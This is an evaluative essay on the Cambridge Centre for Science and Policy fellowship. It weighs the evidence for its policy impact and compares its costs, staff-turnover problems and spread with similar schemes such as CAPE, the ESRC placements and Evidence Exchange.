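The cases show what a meeting can lead to, but not how often it does. CSaP had counted over 7,800 meetings by 2017, and its staff found about 20 pairs. The records would miss any productive meeting that nobody reported, but the interviewees still came from a very small and unusually successful group. Some people on the list who had no outcome to report declined to take part, and others struggled to recall whom they had met after short conversations with several people in a few days.

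Some fellows and researchers had worked together before the fellowship. Musa and Burgess acknowledge that they might have kept collaborating anyway, and that people in similar fields can also meet at conferences. They suggest that CSaP's strength is that it arranges contact deliberately and makes connections firmer. This is plausible, but Musa and Burgess had no comparison group and do not say how many of the pairs already knew each other.

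In their study, Musa and Burgess sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. Bale passed papers by Liddell and Liddicoat to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which was considering updating its guidelines on licensing genetic inventions. Musa and Burgess write in the case study that the research "will help inform" the review of the guidelines, but in their conclusion they write that it already has. Phrases such as "fed into" cause a similar problem, because they could mean that a document changed a decision or only that somebody emailed it.

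Musa and Burgess are more cautious about measuring impact. They accept that they cannot link many of the researchers' contributions to specific policies, and call for better ways to trace them. Vignoles told them that the conversations usually lead to something useful, even though it is hard to identify a specific result. Stephen Elderkin of Highways England could not say exactly what had changed, but was sure that the meetings had informed his organisation's thinking.

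They are probably right that some influence leaves no trace. For example, Elderkin discussed with the engineer Amanda Prorok whether a central system could control road vehicles the way air traffic control directs aircraft, and the conversation reinforced his view that total central control would be impractical. If a meeting like this helps an official avoid a bad project, there is no new policy for an evaluator to find. However, a meeting with no influence would leave the same record. Elderkin's confidence is some evidence that his meetings mattered, but people are not always good at judging what has changed their minds, and he already held this view.

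### The focus on government

Musa and Burgess also report the criticism that the programme has a "skew" towards policy making in government. Some participants thought CSaP was missing an opportunity to connect academics with finance, technology and other industries. Davies, who had pressed CSaP to recruit more widely, argued that companies' own policies and the rules of the financial system matter too.

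The study's detailed cases give this criticism some support. Of the four fellows in them, only Bale was a UK civil servant in 2019. Kahl was with a non-profit organisation, Davies with an international bank and Engin with a university. Four people are too few to show that outsiders make better use of the fellowship, and outsiders may find it easier to point to results. A civil servant's contribution often ends up in a document with many authors, while Kahl and Engin could put their names to an agreement and a conference. Unless CSaP expands the programme, recruiting more people from industry would also leave fewer places for government departments.

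## What studies of similar programmes add

CSaP's surveys and the 2019 interviews had no comparison group. Studies of other fellowships can partly make up for this by showing what similar schemes cost and whether their participants report the same benefits. However, several of the people who wrote these studies have run such schemes or belong to networks that promote them.

### Costs and evaluations

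Buckley and Oliver, in *Policy to research policy fellowship programmes*, summarised their 2024 study of 24 policy-to-research programmes in the UK, Europe and North America. Nicola Buckley helps to run CSaP's programme as its Director of Fellowships and Networks. Kathryn Oliver is a professor at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. They sorted the programmes into three types:

- secondments of three months to a year at a research organisation, full time or part time, with time for the official to do research
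- programmes of meetings that staff arrange around an official's questions, often over about five days, followed by an affiliation of up to two years
- broader fellowships, some of them open to industry and civil society, that can include visits of this sort.

CSaP's fellowship fits the description of the meeting programmes. Buckley and Oliver asked programme managers for costs and, where they could, divided the upper end of each estimate by the number of fellows a year. The average across their data was between £5,000 and £5,500 per fellow. They considered this comparable to the cost of workshops, training and other ways of connecting academics with policy makers, and in some cases lower.

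This average covers very different schemes, including both a year's secondment and five days of meetings, and some employers contribute mainly by continuing to pay a fellow's salary. CSaP's £6,400 fee is the price it charges, so it does not show that the programme costs more than average to run. Researchers' time is also easy to leave out, though thirty one-hour meetings take academics about four working days per fellow, before any preparation.

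Only five of the 24 programmes supplied an evaluation, and some of these were internal documents. Buckley and Oliver concluded that robust evidence was lacking, which is somewhat more credible because Buckley's own programme is of this kind. They recommended studies that measure fellows' knowledge and behaviour before and after the fellowship and follow the fellows for years. They also advised anyone starting a programme to ask whether another activity could achieve the same results at lower cost.

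### CAPE's fellowships

The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) project has had the fullest evaluation of any scheme like CSaP's. Cambridge, Manchester, Northumbria, Nottingham and University College London (UCL) took part. CAPE's fellowships followed the Cambridge model, with some meetings online. According to McAlary, 43 fellows met nearly 400 academics between 2021 and 2023. That is about nine per fellow, roughly a third as many as a CSaP fellow meets.

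Mäkelä and colleagues evaluated the whole CAPE project, which also paid for joint research, ran training and placed academics in policy organisations. They interviewed 129 people, observed 32 events and received 42 replies to a survey, a response rate of 27 per cent. They were independent of the staff who ran CAPE but relied on its coordinators to suggest interviewees. The findings about visiting policy fellows come from a small group, as only ten were interviewed.

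These fellows particularly valued new ways of thinking about a policy problem. One found the conversations "very mind-expanding" and had not expected to discuss the philosopher Michel Foucault. They also credited the coordinators with finding a good range of academics, which supports CSaP's emphasis on brokering. Others found the exchanges too quick and transactional. One compared them to "speed-dating academics", which produced plenty of ideas but gave little help in thinking a problem through. This criticism may apply more to CSaP than to CAPE, because CSaP fits more meetings into a similar programme, although its fellows can return for a further day or a workshop.

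Mäkelä and colleagues found no evidence that CAPE had an impact on policy processes or outcomes. Seventeen of the 42 survey respondents said that their involvement with CAPE had informed the content or direction of a decision or policy. But in interviews, participants described the policy effects they hoped for and gave no specific examples of any that had happened.

CAPE's evaluation gives reason for caution about CSaP's figure of 33 per cent of fellows reporting a direct impact on policy making. A similar share, about 40 per cent, reported this in CAPE's survey, but the evaluators found no clear cases in their interviews. The comparison is loose, because most of CAPE's respondents had taken part in something other than a visiting fellowship. The evaluators also did not show that CAPE had no effect. Their interviews ended in December 2023, when many participants thought it was too early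 to tell, and CAPE's design did not allow a clear comparison between activities.

Mäkelä and colleagues also found that people with experience of working across academia and policy tended to benefit most. Of the survey respondents, 86 per cent had such experience before CAPE. If CSaP also attracts officials who already consult academics, some of the contact they report after the fellowship would have happened without it.

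#### What academics gain

McAlary was coordinating CAPE at Cambridge when he surveyed the academics who had met its fellows. They reported new contacts and a better understanding of how officials make policy, what a department's priorities were and how to present research to suit them. Some enjoyed proposing solutions to a current problem. No respondent was less likely to work with policy organisations afterwards. The respondents had all accepted an invitation and then answered a survey, so their answers are weak evidence about academics who had refused.

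Some meetings led to follow-up, such as an exchange of emails, a presentation to a civil service team, a contribution to a parliamentary group's inquiry or a bid for funding from the fellow's organisation. Several academics said that a lack of money had stopped them from doing more. One had run a useful session with a fellow's team but had no funding to continue.

Mäkelä and colleagues similarly found that, of all CAPE's activities, participants were most consistently positive about its grants for projects that academics and policy partners had developed together. Small grants for the most promising pairs at CSaP might help more of them get beyond a first conversation.

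### Placing researchers in government

In 2021 the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the UK's main public funder of social science, took a different approach by piloting research-to-policy fellowships, which placed academics in government departments for up to 18 months. *Building bridges between research and policy* (Benson-Egglenton and Flinders) puts the cost at £2.5 million for 24 researchers, or about £104,000 each. Other accounts of the pilot count 25 or 26 fellows, which would lower the cost to between £96,000 and £100,000 each.

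The scheme now belongs to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the ESRC's parent body. The later costs in the table come from *Stepping Up* (Morris and Tofts, 2025), an evaluation of the 2023 intake written for UKRI, and from the University of Oxford's *UKRI policy fellowships 2026 (Sector Transition)*.

| Scheme | Who moves | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-to-research programmes, average | Policy professionals | £5,000–£5,500 |
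| ESRC pilot, 2021 | Researchers | about £104,000 |
| UKRI core fellowship, 2023 | Researchers | up to £170,000, of which UKRI paid 80% |
| UKRI core fellowship, 2026 | Researchers | up to £180,000, of which UKRI pays 80% |

One ESRC placement cost about as much as 20 average policy-to-research fellowships, but the money paid for different things, so the comparison does not show that meetings are better value. The ESRC was paying for a researcher's labour, and even the shortest placement, six months at half time, provided about 65 days of work on a project that the researcher and the department had designed together. The cost of a programme like CSaP's is mostly for organising conversations, while employers go on paying the people who have them. Twenty officials who know whom to ask cannot replace a researcher when a department needs someone to build a forecasting model, though a single expert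 on waste management is little help to officials working on prisons.

The placements seem to have produced more specific results. Benson-Egglenton and Flinders reported that fellows had helped to establish international agreements, supported environmental planning over several decades and created tools that officials now use across Whitehall. This is unsurprising, since the fellows spent months on a single project. But the evidence is mainly the testimony of fellows and their hosts, and Matthew Flinders chairs the Universities Policy Engagement Network (UPEN), which promotes this kind of work.

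A fair comparison would start with something a department wants and estimate the cost of each way of getting it. Morris and Tofts recommended that future evaluations compare placements with contract research, consultancy, extra analysts or a part-time course for existing staff. For CSaP, the course would be the most useful comparison, since employers mostly buy the fellowship as training. This would be difficult, because it is "easy to count the cost, but hard to show the value", as one participant remarked at a workshop described in UPEN's *Evaluation of policy fellowships*.

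### Staff turnover

Civil servants often change jobs, which is an obvious objection to a programme meant to build lasting relationships. The ESRC evaluations show how much damage this can do. *Understanding the dynamics of research–policy fellowships* (Flinders and Benson-Egglenton, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 fellows and ten representatives of their hosts. One fellow's manager changed the week before the fellowship began, and the team did almost nothing on the project for the first month. A third manager then took over, who was new to the team and knew less about its priorities. Of the 28 hosts invited to be interviewed in early 2024, four had already left.

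Hosts recognised the problem, and one pointed out that a department might have many people who were comfortable working with academics today but lose a lot of them within two years. Participants from the 2023 intake, whose placements coincided with the 2024 general election, told Morris and Tofts that relationships were the scheme's greatest strength but were hard to sustain as staff and priorities changed.

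The objection is less damaging to CSaP, because a Policy Fellow who changes department can still email everyone they met in Cambridge. A researcher on a placement depends on one team, and may have to start again when its manager leaves. Fellows' job changes could even spread the benefit, if they introduce researchers to their new colleagues.

How far this works depends on the new job. An official who moves from energy to prisons will have little use for a specialist in heat pumps, but might keep the habit of consulting researchers. The researcher may also lose a contact in the old department. None of the evaluations tests whether contacts last after a change of job. For placements, the Sheffield evaluators recommended giving each fellow two contacts in the department, so that one departure would do less harm.

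### A crowded field

The Institute for Government, a think tank, examined the wider system in July 2026 in *Government and academia* (McAlary, Grama and Sigdel, 2026). The study combined desk research with interviews with more than 30 current and former senior officials, academics and people whose job is to connect them. McAlary and his colleagues are critical of how schemes of this kind have multiplied, although he had coordinated CAPE at Cambridge and might be expected to favour them.

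They found that universities had greatly expanded their work with government. CAPE alone received £3.9 million from Research England, a public funder of universities, and another £6 million from the universities that took part. A 2022 mapping identified at least 46 university units for policy engagement, and more have opened since. Many of these do similar things, partly because universities compete, and busy officials can struggle to know where to go. Mäkelä and colleagues had heard the same complaint from CAPE's participants, some of whom were tired of attending different forums and repeating themselves.

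McAlary and colleagues place much of the responsibility on government. Departments publish lists of research questions, but often don't make clear what they want from academics or who is in charge of working with them. They recommend that each department write a strategy for working with academics and give staff time to carry it out. Their main example is the Ministry of Justice, where a small team built a network of more than 400 experts and runs monthly seminars.

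A broker such as CSaP can save an official from searching dozens of universities, but every university that sets up its own broker gives officials one more place to look. A fellowship also addresses one person's questions, which may not be the ones that matter most to the department.

The interviews support the idea that officials should have contacts before they need them. McAlary and colleagues report that officials greatly value expert networks when making policy under pressure, because a trusted academic can respond quickly. CAPE's participants, by contrast, thought fellowships unsuitable for urgent needs. Both can be right, because a fellowship takes weeks to arrange but a former fellow can phone someone the same afternoon.

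#### Fast summaries of evidence

Since the Covid pandemic, officials have also wanted quicker summaries of research, and funders are paying for AI to produce them. UKRI and the UK's science department have put £11.5 million into METIUS, a consortium that plans to give policy makers faster summaries suited to their needs. Nesta is developing Policy Atlas, a tool for searching and summarising evidence and simulating the effects of policies.

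McAlary and colleagues expect officials and researchers to continue to need close contact, because people will still have to define the right questions, interpret the findings and ensure the results are credible. They may be too confident about the questions, since AI tools can help define those too. If officials can get a reliable summary in minutes, an hour with a researcher becomes a poor way to find out what the literature contains. A meeting is still useful when the researcher knows something unpublished, or when the official wants someone to consult again later.

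### How the model has spread

CSaP has extended its fellowship to other universities through affiliates. Durham University, for example, hosts visiting policy professionals mainly through its associate membership of CSaP, according to the UK government's *Directory of exchange schemes from academia to policy*.

Three German universities, in Frankfurt, Mainz and Darmstadt, adopted the model in 2016 as the Mercator Science-Policy Fellowship, named after the foundation that funded it. The Centre for Science and Policy's *German universities launch science-policy Fellowship* (2016) reports that the first 18 fellows met more than 100 researchers in their first few days. Goethe University Frankfurt acknowledges the Centre as the inspiration, and the meetings work in much the same way as in Cambridge. But the German fellowship is free, and it also admits people from the media.

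By June 2023 Goethe University Frankfurt and its partners had accepted 210 fellows, or about 30 a year. They have since added ENGAGEgreen, an EU-funded project on green and digital policy with eight universities in five countries. Both fellowships were still running in 2025/26. The German programme shows that other universities can organise such meetings and attract participants without Cambridge's name. But it is free, and demand for a free programme is weaker evidence of its value than demand for one that employers pay for.

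#### Evidence Exchange

CSaP's largest expansion is Evidence Exchange (EvEx), which began on 1 February 2026 with a £3.75 million grant from the ESRC. The University of Cambridge advertised for a project manager to run it across seven universities for three and a half years. The other six are Edinburgh, King's College London, Manchester, Queen's University Belfast, Swansea and UCL. *King's joins new national consortium, Evidence Exchange* (King's College London, 2026) also lists Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Huw Price set up, as a member.

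The consortium plans a "Digital Campus", a website where public servants can find courses and exchange schemes in one place. This would address the confusion that McAlary and colleagues describe if officials use the site and universities keep it up to date. EvEx will also offer longer fellowships and secondments, hold workshops and policy hackathons, match policy professionals with research projects, and support activity outside London. At Buckley and Oliver's average cost, the grant could have paid for about 700 fellowships, roughly as many as CSaP has run in total. The ESRC is therefore relying on a shared system to achieve more than extra places would.

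So far, EvEx has mostly been hiring staff and inviting other organisations to join. CSaP has a project coordinator in post. In April, the existential risk centre advertised for a researcher, funded until July 2029, to develop training and workshops (University of Cambridge, *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)*, 2026). In September, *EvEx Associate Policy Fellowship 2027* (Peng, 2026), a notice on a funding opportunities website, reported that UK research organisations could now apply for up to £62,500 to host policy fellowships.

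That sum would fund about a dozen fellowships at the average cost, or far fewer if it also had to cover salaries. The new hosts will need people who can match an official's questions to the right researchers, and most will lack the contacts that CSaP has built since 2009.
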